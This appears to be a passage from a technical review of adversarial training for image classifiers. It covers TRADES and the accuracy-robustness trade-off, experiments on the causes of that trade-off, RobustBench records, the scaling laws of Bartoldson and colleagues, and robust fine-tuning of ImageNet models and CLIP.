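|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 10.42% |

Judged by PGD, the unstable network was better on both measures. Under AutoAttack, it was only about half as robust as the other.

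### The 2019 results and later tests

Zhang and colleagues obtained their best-known results on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, WRN-34-10. With 1/λ = 6, it had 84.92% standard accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. With 1/λ = 1, it had 88.64% and 49.14%, both higher than the 87.30% and 47.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network. A version of TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions.

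Accuracy varied widely across the attacks of the time. The network trained with 1/λ = 6 kept 81.58% accuracy under LBFGS and 56.43% under 1,000 steps of PGD. The test procedure was also slightly unclear, since *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) reports that the TRADES test code started PGD from a random point, contrary to the description in the TRADES paper.

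Croce and Hein later tested the same network with AutoAttack and measured 53.08% robust accuracy, 3.35 points below the 1,000-step figure. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the robust accuracy of a TRADES network fell from 95.60% to 92.81%.

TRADES kept most of its advantage in these stronger tests. Under AutoAttack, its CIFAR-10 network has a robust error of 46.92%, made up of 15.08% standard error and 31.84% boundary error. The network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust error of 55.96%, made up of 12.86% standard error and 43.10% boundary error. TRADES reduced the boundary error by 11.3 points but increased the standard error by 2.2 points. The comparison slightly favours TRADES because, according to the public leaderboard RobustBench, it was tested at a radius of 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255.

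These figures can be improved even with the same method, data and architecture. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) retrained the TRADES network and changed only the weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small, from 0.0002 to 0.0005. Standard accuracy rose to about 85.5% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose to about 54%. Many later networks on the RobustBench leaderboard are better still on both measures, often with extra training data.

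## Training experiments on why robust models lose accuracy

Raising the weight on the robustness term in TRADES lowers standard accuracy, but this result does not show why. To find the cause, researchers change one part of training, such as the images, the labels or the loss, and measure the effect on standard and robust accuracy. Possible causes include poor generalisation, the loss of useful but fragile features, decision boundaries pushed too far from the images, and training images that are too hard to learn robustly.

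### Poor generalisation

Yang and colleagues argued that the distance between classes means an accurate and robust classifier should exist, so they compared six training methods to see why none finds it. Two are milder than adversarial training. Gradient regularisation penalises steep gradients, and locally linear regularisation penalises curvature of the loss around each image. Their version of robust self-training used only labelled images. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 under ten steps of PGD. The robust training accuracies are the test accuracies plus the reported gaps.

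| Method | Standard, training | Standard, test | Robust, training | Robust, test | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 425.7 |
| Gradient regularisation | 94.90% | 80.74% | 25.26% | 21.32% | 28.5 |
| Locally linear | 100.00% | 91.44% | 26.55% | 22.05% | 94.7 |
| Robust self-training | 99.73% | 83.87% | 85.29% | 41.75% | 23.8 |
| Adversarial training | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% | 26.2 |
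| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% | 13.1 |

The adversarially trained network fits its training images almost perfectly and still classifies 93% of them correctly under attack. Its accuracy under attack is 49.94 points lower on new images. The network is therefore large enough to fit the training set, and most of its failures occur on new images.

The last column measures local smoothness, meaning how slowly the network's outputs change around an image:

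average over x of max over x′ of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

The numerator adds up the absolute changes in all outputs, and x′ ranges over the allowed versions of x. A value of 26 means changing the pixels by up to 0.01 changes the outputs by at most about 0.26 in total for an average image. Yang and colleagues searched for the steepest x′ with a method like PGD, so the true slopes may be higher.

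The most robust methods also produced the smoothest networks, but smoothness alone does not explain robustness, because a function can change slowly and still have its decision boundary close to many images. Gradient regularisation and adversarial training produced networks with nearly the same slope, but adversarial training gave twice the robust accuracy.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step and usually improves generalisation. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, dropout raised the standard accuracy of TRADES (1/λ = 3) from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 7.5 points to 0.5 for standard accuracy and from 33.3 to 7.9 for robust accuracy. Much of the narrowing in robust accuracy came from a worse fit to the training images,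 on which it fell from 87.7% to 70.3%.

An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.66% accuracy on SVHN, still 2.6 points higher than TRADES. Poor generalisation cannot explain this gap, since the TRADES network was only 94.6% accurate on its training images. Dropout had less effect on CIFAR-10. It raised the robust accuracy of TRADES (1/λ = 6) from 48.58% to 52.32% but left standard accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.69%. With plain adversarial training, it raised standard accuracy from 83.51% to 85.20% and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

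Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods. Their experiment partly supports this, because dropout improved both standard and adversarial accuracy in several cases without any new data. However, they kept the training set fixed, so they can't rule out a shortage of data, which would also produce a large gap between training and test accuracy.

### Useful features that an attack can reverse

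In the digit experiment of Tsipras and colleagues, linear classifiers gained accuracy and lost robustness as they used more of the weakly correlated pixels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in deep networks. Their definition of a robust feature applies to any function g that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, g is useful if the average of y · g(x) exceeds some positive threshold, and robust if it still does under attack. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) restate this definition in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*.

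Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features could help:

1. They took a training picture, for example of a dog, and picked a class at random, for example "cat".
2. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network labelled it "cat".
3. They stored the altered picture with the label "cat", although people would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, without adversarial training.

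The new network classified 63.3% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. The visible objects in its training pictures had no relation to the labels, so it must have learned from the faint patterns the attack had added. In a stricter version, the researchers chose each false label according to the true class, so the visible object consistently matched a wrong label. The network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly.

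In the reverse experiment, they built pictures that kept mainly the features a robust network relies on. A network given ordinary training on those pictures had some robustness but lower standard accuracy than one trained the same way on the originals.

Non-robust features predicted the labels of real photographs in these experiments, so they are hard to dismiss as noise. But the experiments do not show that a network needs these features to be accurate, since a better robust network might get the same information from the shapes that people see. They also do not measure how much of the usual loss in standard accuracy comes from giving up these features.

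Lee and colleagues found a similar contrast within CIFAR-10. They ranked the training images by how often networks misclassified them during training, then trained new networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest.

| Training images | Ordinary training, standard | Adversarial training, standard | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
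| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

Models learned almost as much from the hard images as from the easy ones with ordinary training, but almost nothing from the hard images with adversarial training. Lee and colleagues conclude that hard images contain non-robust features and peculiarities that a network can only memorise. This explanation fits the table well, but so does the possibility that hard images have robust features that take far more than 10,000 examples to learn.

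### Boundaries pushed too far

A robust network needs its decision boundary at least ε away from each image, but the training loss keeps falling as the boundary moves further away. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training widens the margin more than necessary along certain adversarial directions, which hurts accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) gives the same explanation.

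Suppose a cat picture lies at 0 on a line, a dog picture lies at 2.2, and an attack can move either one by at most ε = 1. A boundary anywhere between 1 and 1.2 protects both. If training pushes the boundary out to 2.5, the cat picture is no better protected against attacks of this size, and the network misclassifies the dog picture even without an attack.

The remedy is helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which adds a third term to the TRADES loss. For each image x, HAT finds a harmful change δ and doubles it to get a helper example, x + 2δ. According to *HALO* (2025), the helper's label is the one an ordinary, non-robust network predicts at x + δ. In the example, if that network classifies the point at 1 as a dog, training labels the point at 2 "dog" and pulls the boundary back below 2. The dog at 2.2 is then classified correctly, although it is not yet robust.

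*HALO* describes HAT as having a better trade-off than TRADES at similar robust accuracy. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists a ResNet-18 trained with HAT at 84.90% standard accuracy and 49.08% under AutoAttack. Those figures are 5.2 and 1.5 points higher than those of the TRADES ResNet-18 that Wang, Ye and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Alignment* (2026). With the larger WRN-34-10, HAT reaches 86.12% and 51.75%, while the original TRADES network reached 84.92% and 53.08%. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues list HAT at 59.19% and 23.75% and TRADES at 55.39% and 24.51%.

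Standard accuracy is higher in all three comparisons, but robust accuracy is lower in two of them. The networks come from training runs with different settings, so a one-point difference in robust accuracy means little. HAT also trains the network to give some of the ordinary network's answers. That could raise standard accuracy by itself, so the improvement does not prove that excessive margin caused the loss.

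### Hard and borderline training images

Researchers disagree about how to train on images that a robust network still gets wrong or only just gets right. Wang and colleagues note that some methods give images near the decision boundary more weight, while others attack them less strongly or give them less weight. Three recent methods are based on different explanations of the problem.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that adversarial training makes a network learn the images it fails on too well. They measured how much perturbing an image changed a network's output scores. In an ordinary network tested with random noise, the scores changed more on images that the network then misclassified. In an adversarially trained network under a PGD attack, the scores changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on those where it failed.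 Wang and Liu conclude that the adversarially trained network has learned to ignore changes to the images it fails on and can no longer use those changes to improve its decision boundary.

However, their measurement has a simpler explanation. The failures include images that the network misclassified before the attack, which count as failures even if their scores don't change. For the same method and architecture, Wang and Liu report 82.92% standard accuracy and 50.61% accuracy under PGD. At those rates, such images make up about a third of the failures. The rest lie closer to the decision boundary than the successes, so a smaller change pushes them across.

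Wang and Liu's method adds a penalty that pushes scores to change evenly along the path from an image to its attacked version, so that the scores halfway along are halfway between those at the two ends. This encourages local linearity, which they acknowledge earlier work had linked to smoother boundaries. The penalty does not specifically undo the fault they describe, because it would also be zero for a network whose scores did not change at all.

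Wang and colleagues changed the strength of the attacks during training. They defined boundary images as those the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack of a tenth of the usual radius (0.8/255). Weakening or removing the attacks on these images hardly affected robust accuracy, while moderate attacks on them improved standard accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all other correctly classified images reduced robustness sharply.

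The two groups probably differ greatly in size. The baseline network loses about 31 points of accuracy between no attack and an attack at the full radius. If that loss were spread evenly over the radius, only about 3% of images would fall within the first tenth, and changing how a network trains on so few images would hardly affect its robustness, whichever images they were. A random group of the same size would be a fairer comparison. The final method uses the weaker attacks on boundary images and adds a consistency term, which trains the network to make its prediction on a mix of two attacked images match the mix of its predictions on the unattacked ones. In an ablation, each change alone raised both clean and robust accuracy.

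When Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 hardest images from adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, but standard accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71% and left standard accuracy nearly unchanged at 87.27%. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, removing the hardest tenth instead lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 83.04% to 82.70%.

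They then kept all the images and softened the labels of the hard ones. Label smoothing trains a network toward, say, 90% confidence in the correct class instead of 100%. In their version, the easiest image keeps its full label and harder images get progressively softer ones. The table shows the effect of the three methods on CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack for the first two methods and with a similar suite, adaptive auto attack, for the third. MART is similar to TRADES but concentrates its penalty on misclassified images.

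| Change | Base method and network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even score changes | Adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 82.92% → 83.20% | 46.74% → 48.00% |
| Even score changes | TRADES, ResNet-18 | 79.67% → 80.02% | 47.62% → 47.47% |
| Even score changes | MART, ResNet-18 | 77.93% → 75.44% | 46.70% → 47.03% |
| Weaker attacks and consistency | Adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 82.92% → 83.69% | 46.74% → 47.94% |
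| Weaker attacks and consistency | Adversarial training, WRN-28-10 | 87.49% → 87.54% | 50.96% → 51.76% |
| Softer labels for hard images | Adversarial training, WRN-28-10 | 87.19% → 87.13% | 51.80% → 54.03% |
| Softer labels for hard images | TRADES, WRN-28-10 | 85.66% → 85.36% | 54.08% → 55.19% |

Robust accuracy usually rises by one or two points, and standard accuracy rises by less than one or falls. On CIFAR-100, softer labels improved TRADES more clearly, raising standard accuracy from 60.78% to 63.32% and robust accuracy from 28.05% to 29.68%. All the CIFAR-10 networks in the table are still more than seven points below the roughly 95% that ordinary training reaches, so these methods leave most of the lost accuracy unexplained.

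The comparison by Lee and colleagues separates causes best, because it includes uniform label smoothing with the same average strength as smoothing by difficulty. In adversarial training, uniform smoothing gave 51.99% robust accuracy, barely above the baseline, while smoothing by difficulty gave 54.03%. The gain in robustness therefore depends on which images get the softer labels. But removing hard images lowered standard accuracy, so those images can't be why adversarial training reduces it.

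The other two methods lack such a control. Both make a network's outputs vary more regularly between nearby inputs and give gains of similar size, so the results cannot show whether the cause was excessive learning of failures or badly chosen attack strengths. Judging these gains also requires strong attacks. On SVHN, softer labels raised accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 76.53%, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under the stronger suite.

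### Changes that raise standard accuracy

Training on adversarial examples can also improve standard accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) showed this on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Xie, Tan and colleagues suspected that when such training lowers accuracy, the cause is batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Attacked images produce different means and variances from unaltered ones, but an ordinary network uses one set of statistics for both.

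The AdvProp training method keeps a separate set of normalisation layers for attacked images and shares all other weights. At test time the network uses only the layers for unaltered images. AdvProp raised the standard accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Features learned from attacked images can therefore help with unaltered ones, but that benefit can be lost when both kinds of image share normalisation layers. AdvProp does not remove the trade-off, because it is designed to improve standard accuracy and the network it uses at test time is not meant to resist attacks.

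In a small experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger convolutional network on handwritten digits at a perturbation radius of 0.1. Both accuracies rose in one network, and the results also showed the effect of network size.

| Network | Ordinary, standard | Ordinary, robust | TRADES (1/λ = 6), standard | TRADES (1/λ = 6), robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 99.20% | 59.83% | 97.54% | 93.68% |
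| Larger | 99.51% | 86.01% | 99.59% | 98.73% |

With the smaller network, TRADES lowered standard accuracy by 1.7 points. The trained network was only 97.50% accurate on its training images, so it had failed to fit them. With the larger network, TRADES raised standard accuracy by 0.08 points, or eight of the 10,000 test images, which may be chance. Even so, the smaller network's drop clearly came from the model or its training rather than from the digits.

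Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, raised standard accuracy without adversarial training to see whether robustness would fall. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of constant-valued pixels. The standard accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, and its accuracy under PGD attack fell from 0.07% to 0.00%. They interpret the drop in robustness as a consequence of the higher accuracy. In their account, the network forms steep slopes along the inserted pixels, which never varied in training, and the attack follows those slopes.

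The fall in robustness is too small to support that conclusion, since the original network had almost no robustness. The attacker could also change the inserted pixels, so the two networks faced different attacks. Accuracy may have risen because the network's first layer halves the resolution of its input, which discards a lot of detail from a picture of 32 × 32 pixels and less from an enlarged one.

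Bai and colleagues also reset the inserted pixels to their constant values after each attack, which raised accuracy to 88.11% under PGD and 86.25% under AutoAttack. This confirms that the attacks had relied mostly on the inserted pixels. It does not show that the network resists changes to the original pixels, because the attacker did not know about the reset and had no reason to concentrate on them. After the reset, accuracy was 60.02% under a basic iterative attack with only ten steps, much lower than under PGD with twenty. An attacker who planned for the reset would probably do far more damage, and Bai and colleagues say they do not offer it as an undefeatable defence.

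## What larger datasets and models do to the gap

Training larger networks on many more images has improved robust accuracy far more than the changes to losses and labels described so far, which mostly moved it by a point or two. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the network of Mądry and colleagues has 87% standard and 44% robust accuracy, while the best network on the public leaderboard now has almost 94% and 74%. Both accuracies rose together, which counts against the idea that the early drop in standard accuracy was unavoidable. How much of that drop remains depends on which ordinary network one uses for comparison.

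### The CIFAR-10 record

The figures in the next table come from RobustBench, which tests networks with AutoAttack and lowers a network's score when someone finds a stronger attack. Carmon and colleagues (2019) used robust self-training with extra real images. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) used much larger networks. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) switched to synthetic images, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used images from a newer generator. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) holds the current record.

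A name such as WRN-70-16 gives a wide residual network's depth in layers (70) and its width multiplier (16).

| Work | Network and parameters | Extra images | Standard | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | WRN-34-10, about 46 million | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | WRN-34-10, about 46 million | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | WRN-28-10, about 37 million | real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
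| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-70-16, 267 million | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-70-16, 267 million | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | WRN-70-16, 267 million | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | WRN-70-16, 267 million | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WRN-82-8, 79 million | 300 million synthetic | 93.11% | 71.59% |
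| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WRN-94-16, 366 million | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The entry in the last row still led the leaderboard in April 2026, and the other rows show earlier results. At that time the leaderboard had no entries dated 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that progress has stopped, because fewer groups may be submitting their networks.

A later method, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the trained WRN-94-16 that suppresses small deviations of internal values from their means. This seemed to improve robust accuracy, which was 75.28% under AutoAttack. But an attack that replaced the new operation with a smoother one when calculating gradients reduced it to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's score. Some other entries exceed 95% standard accuracy by combining an ordinary network with a robust one rather than training a single network.

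In 2019, a network trained with bilateral adversarial training had 92.80% standard accuracy but only 29.35% robust accuracy. The current leader's standard accuracy is 0.9 points higher, and its robust accuracy is 44 points higher. Anyone who treated the tradeoff among the best networks of 2019 as a fixed limit would have greatly underestimated how robust such an accurate network could be.

### How much standard accuracy is still lost

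RobustBench also lists an ordinary network with 94.78% standard accuracy and no robustness. The current leader is only 1.1 points less accurate, compared with 7.6 points for the network of Mądry and colleagues. But this comparison understates the leader's loss of accuracy, because the ordinary network is a WRN-28-10, roughly a tenth of the leader's size, and ordinary training can produce more accurate networks. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, which makes the loss closer to six points.

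A fair comparison would use the same architecture and the same images for standard and adversarial training. Neither the leaderboard nor the paper lists a WRN-94-16 with standard training on the same 300 million synthetic images. The closest match with extra data is Raghunathan and colleagues' self-training experiment, where a gap of 4.6 points remained.

Even without a matched network for comparison, the leading network's errors limit how large an unavoidable loss can be. That network misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered test images, so a classifier with its 73.7% robust accuracy need not lose more than 6.3 points of standard accuracy, even compared with a perfect classifier. The network of Mądry and colleagues gave a limit of 12.9 points, and only for classifiers with 44% robust accuracy. Both limits have a sampling error of well under a point and depend on AutoAttack not having missed many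 successful attacks.

This reasoning doesn't cover higher levels of robustness. A classifier with 90% robust accuracy might have to sacrifice more standard accuracy, less, or none. The reasoning also doesn't explain the remaining six points. The training images may still be too few or too unlike real photographs, and the network may be too small. Part of the loss may also come from Bartoldson and colleagues' choice to set the robustness weight in the TRADES loss to 5. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a weight that high lowered standard accuracy considerably. Nobody knows how much standard accuracy a smaller weight would recover at this scale.

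For a weaker attacker, limited to an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the loss in standard accuracy had nearly vanished from the leaderboard by 2020. An early version of RobustBench lists a WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained on extra real images, with 94.74% standard and 80.53% robust accuracy. An ordinary WRN-28-10 had 94.78% standard accuracy. Without the extra images, the WRN-70-16 had 90.90% standard and 74.50% robust accuracy. The ordinary network was smaller and had no extra data, so the true loss was probably larger than 0.04 points.

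Standard and robust accuracy have also risen on CIFAR-100, both by almost ten points on the same architecture. The networks of Pang and colleagues reached 65.56% standard and 33.05% robust accuracy with a million synthetic images. The leader on RobustBench, by Wang, Pang and colleagues, has 75.22% and 42.66% with 50 million.

### Data or size

Most entries in the record changed several things at once, but some papers report pairs of networks that differ mainly in data or in size, so the effects of the two can be separated.

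| Change | Standard | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network, no extra images (WRN-34-20 to WRN-70-16) | 85.64% → 85.29% | 56.82% → 57.14% |
| Larger network, extra real images (WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16) | 89.48% → 91.10% | 62.76% → 65.87% |
| Larger network, 100 million synthetic images (WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16) | 87.50% → 88.74% | 63.38% → 66.10% |
| Extra real images, same network (WRN-70-16) | 85.29% → 91.10% | 57.14% → 65.87% |

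The three pairs without synthetic images come from the 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues, and the other pair comes from their 2021 paper. Extra images helped most, adding 5.8 points of standard accuracy and 8.7 points of robust accuracy. A larger network added one to three points when trained with extra images and almost nothing when trained on only the original 50,000. The last comparison slightly understates the effect of size, since the WRN-34-20 is already a big network. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a shortage of training images had caused much of the early loss.

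Prach and Lampert reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of network, whose robustness can be certified because each layer's output never changes by more than its input does. They trained these networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mostly with an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, and found that the size of the training set was the main factor in robust accuracy. They also tested whether the restricted architecture caused the shortfall in robust accuracy. The networks could fit the training images robustly, and they could classify new images well when robustness was not required, but they could not do both on new images.

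### What synthetic images add

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. A trainer can produce as many labelled pictures this way as the available computing power allows. The usual measure of their quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the averages and spread of the features that a recognition network extracts from real and synthetic pictures. An FID of 0 means these statistics match exactly, and higher values mean poorer pictures.

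The quality of extra training images seems to matter more than their quantity. With a WRN-28-10, Gowal and colleagues reached 87.50% standard and 63.38% robust accuracy using 100 million synthetic images. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 92.44% and 67.31% with the same architecture and only 20 million images from a better generator. Their training settings also differed, so the generator may not explain the whole improvement. Early synthetic images were also less useful for training than real ones. In a 2021 paper by Rebuffi and colleagues, a WRN-70-16 had 92.23% standard accuracy with extra real images and 88.54% with a million synthetic ones.

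In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the 2023 record with a network trained entirely on synthetic images, each used once. It reached 93.27% standard and 71.7% robust accuracy.

The gains from synthetic images complicate the claim that robust training merely lacks data. RobustBench does not count synthetic images as extra data. If a generator has learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, any gain in the robust network must come from those pictures, combined with the generator's built-in assumptions about what images look like. In that case, adversarial training on the original pictures had left useful information unused, which is a fault of the method. Extra real photographs, by contrast, add new information.

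The two explanations overlap, because a given training procedure may need millions of images while a better one could get the same result from fewer. The success of synthetic images fits both explanations but fits poorly with the idea that the 2019 networks' accuracy was near a limit set by the photographs.

### The scaling law

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this progress could go. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They made seven kinds of training images, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54, by changing the generator and the number of noise-removal steps. They then fitted formulas for the loss on attacked CIFAR-10 test images.

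One of their formulas, with the fitted constants filled in, is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + F)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images the network sees, and F is the FID of those images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third does not depend on N or D, so the loss cannot fall below it. Better images lower the third term but raise the second, so there is more to gain from adding images.

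To get from loss to robust accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

This is accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, which is typically about a percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. The next table applies the two formulas to several cases. Its values are this report's own calculations from the rounded constants, so the last digit is uncertain.

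| Parameters | Images seen | FID | Loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 366 million | 500 million | 1.65 | 0.695 | 73.7% |
| 732 million | 1 billion | 1.65 | 0.675 | 75.2% |
| 366 million | 500 million | 0 | 0.638 | 78.0% |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1.65 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| unlimited | unlimited | 0 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

The first row describes the record-holding network, which was trained on 500 million images, some of them more than once. Its measured score of 73.71% under AutoAttack is about a point above the formula's prediction, perhaps because its training also included real CIFAR-10 images. Doubling both the network and the number of images would take four times the computing power and add about 1.5 points. Perfect synthetic images would add more than four points with no increase in size.

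According to the formula, when the images are good, the network and the training set should grow at nearly the same rate. By that standard, the previous record-holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network less than a third of its size and improved robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Standard accuracy hardly changed, falling from 93.25% to 93.11%.

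### How far the predictions reach

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They put human performance at about 90% too, based on a small test on attacked images, and estimate that reaching it would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Adversarial training takes a lot of computing partly because each update requires a ten-step attack. By their count, one update takes about as much computing as 27 passes of the images through the network, compared with three in ordinary training.

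The fitted constants imply that the best way to use 10^30 operations is to train a network with about 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images. That network would be about 9,000 times as large as any in the fit and would see about 450,000 times as many images. The extrapolation therefore extends to about 4 billion times the computation of the largest fitted run. Even at that scale, the formula predicts 88.7%, about a point short of the plateau.

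Within the tested range, the formula predicted the loss well for two kinds of synthetic images not used to fit it, with FIDs of 1.76 and 14.26. But the largest fitted runs have a predicted robust accuracy of only about 71%. The plateau is almost 20 points higher, and it depends on a loss floor that no run came close to.

The floor also depends on which formula is used. A second formula, in which poor images limit the benefit of a larger training set, puts the lowest possible loss at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which converts in the same way to a plateau of about 87%. The first formula fits the worst images poorly. For both fits, Bartoldson and colleagues left out small networks trained on large sets of good images, because those networks did worse than predicted. Including them in the first fit raises the floor only slightly, to 0.49.

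The straight line from loss to accuracy also can't hold at low losses, because it predicts accuracy above 100% when the loss falls below about 0.34. All the fitted networks were wide residual networks trained in one way on one dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues expect better architectures and more efficient training to help, and a different architecture could have a different floor.

Robust accuracy could plateau without there being a trade-off. If the best possible classifier had 100% standard and 90% robust accuracy, nobody would have to choose between the two. The formula can't be used to tell whether this is the case, because it predicts a loss that combines errors on unaltered images with changes under attack, and doesn't predict standard accuracy separately. Of the two networks by Bartoldson and colleagues on the leaderboard, the one with higher robust accuracy also has slightly higher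 standard accuracy, 93.68% compared with 93.11%.

### ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and its photographs are larger and more varied than those in CIFAR-10. Researchers usually test robustness on it at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 value, so scores on the two datasets are not comparable.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared two modern families of network. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another, while ConvNeXts apply small filters across the picture. Small changes in architecture and training had a large effect on robustness. The most important change was to the stem, the part of the network that first processes the pixels. The usual stem cuts the picture into separate patches in one step. Replacing it with several convolutional layers improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, and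 improved it even more against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training.

A better design, rather than more photographs, produced the improvement, so the earlier networks had not reached a limit set by the data. The improvement is in robust accuracy, though, and measuring the loss of standard accuracy would again require a comparison with an ordinary network that has the same stem and training images.

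*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) argues for increasing both data and model size, citing the 50 million extra images used to set the CIFAR-10 records and the good ImageNet results of large networks such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. It identifies the computation needed to attack every image during training as the main obstacle. This is why robust training has lagged far behind ordinary training in scale, and why matched pairs of very large networks are hard to find.

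### Vision-language models

Vision-language models allow a comparison that is missing for CIFAR-10, between a robust network and an ordinary one of the same size with the same initial training. CLIP, one of the best known, was trained on a web-scale collection of images and text. It turns a picture and a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. To classify a picture, it picks the class whose phrase is most similar, with no training on that particular dataset. Researchers usually make CLIP robust by fine-tuning it on attacked images, so they can compare the result with the original CLIP.

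*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three fine-tuned versions of CLIP: TeCoA, TGA and FARE. Each was trained for two passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, with attacks at a radius of 4/255. FARE's average standard accuracy on 16 datasets was 56.2%, 13.6 points below the original CLIP's 69.8%.

Nie and colleagues replaced CLIP's layers with FARE's, one after another, to find out where the robustness comes from. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, replacing only the first layer raised robust accuracy from zero to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention block, which combines information from different parts of the picture, raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little. On Flowers102, a set of flower photographs not used in fine-tuning, replacing more layers gradually lowered both standard and robust accuracy.

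Nie and colleagues attribute that decline to overfitting, in which the deeper layers adapt to ImageNet and lose some of what CLIP learned from the web. If so, much of FARE's lost accuracy comes from fine-tuning on a narrower set of images, not from robustness. The importance of the first layers is also consistent with the effect of the stem in Singh and colleagues' ImageNet experiments.

FARE's first layer responds more to broad shapes and less to fine detail, where adversarial changes often lie. Its first attention block produces almost the same output whatever the picture. The block's output for a blank white image had an average similarity of 0.95 to its output for other pictures, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP.

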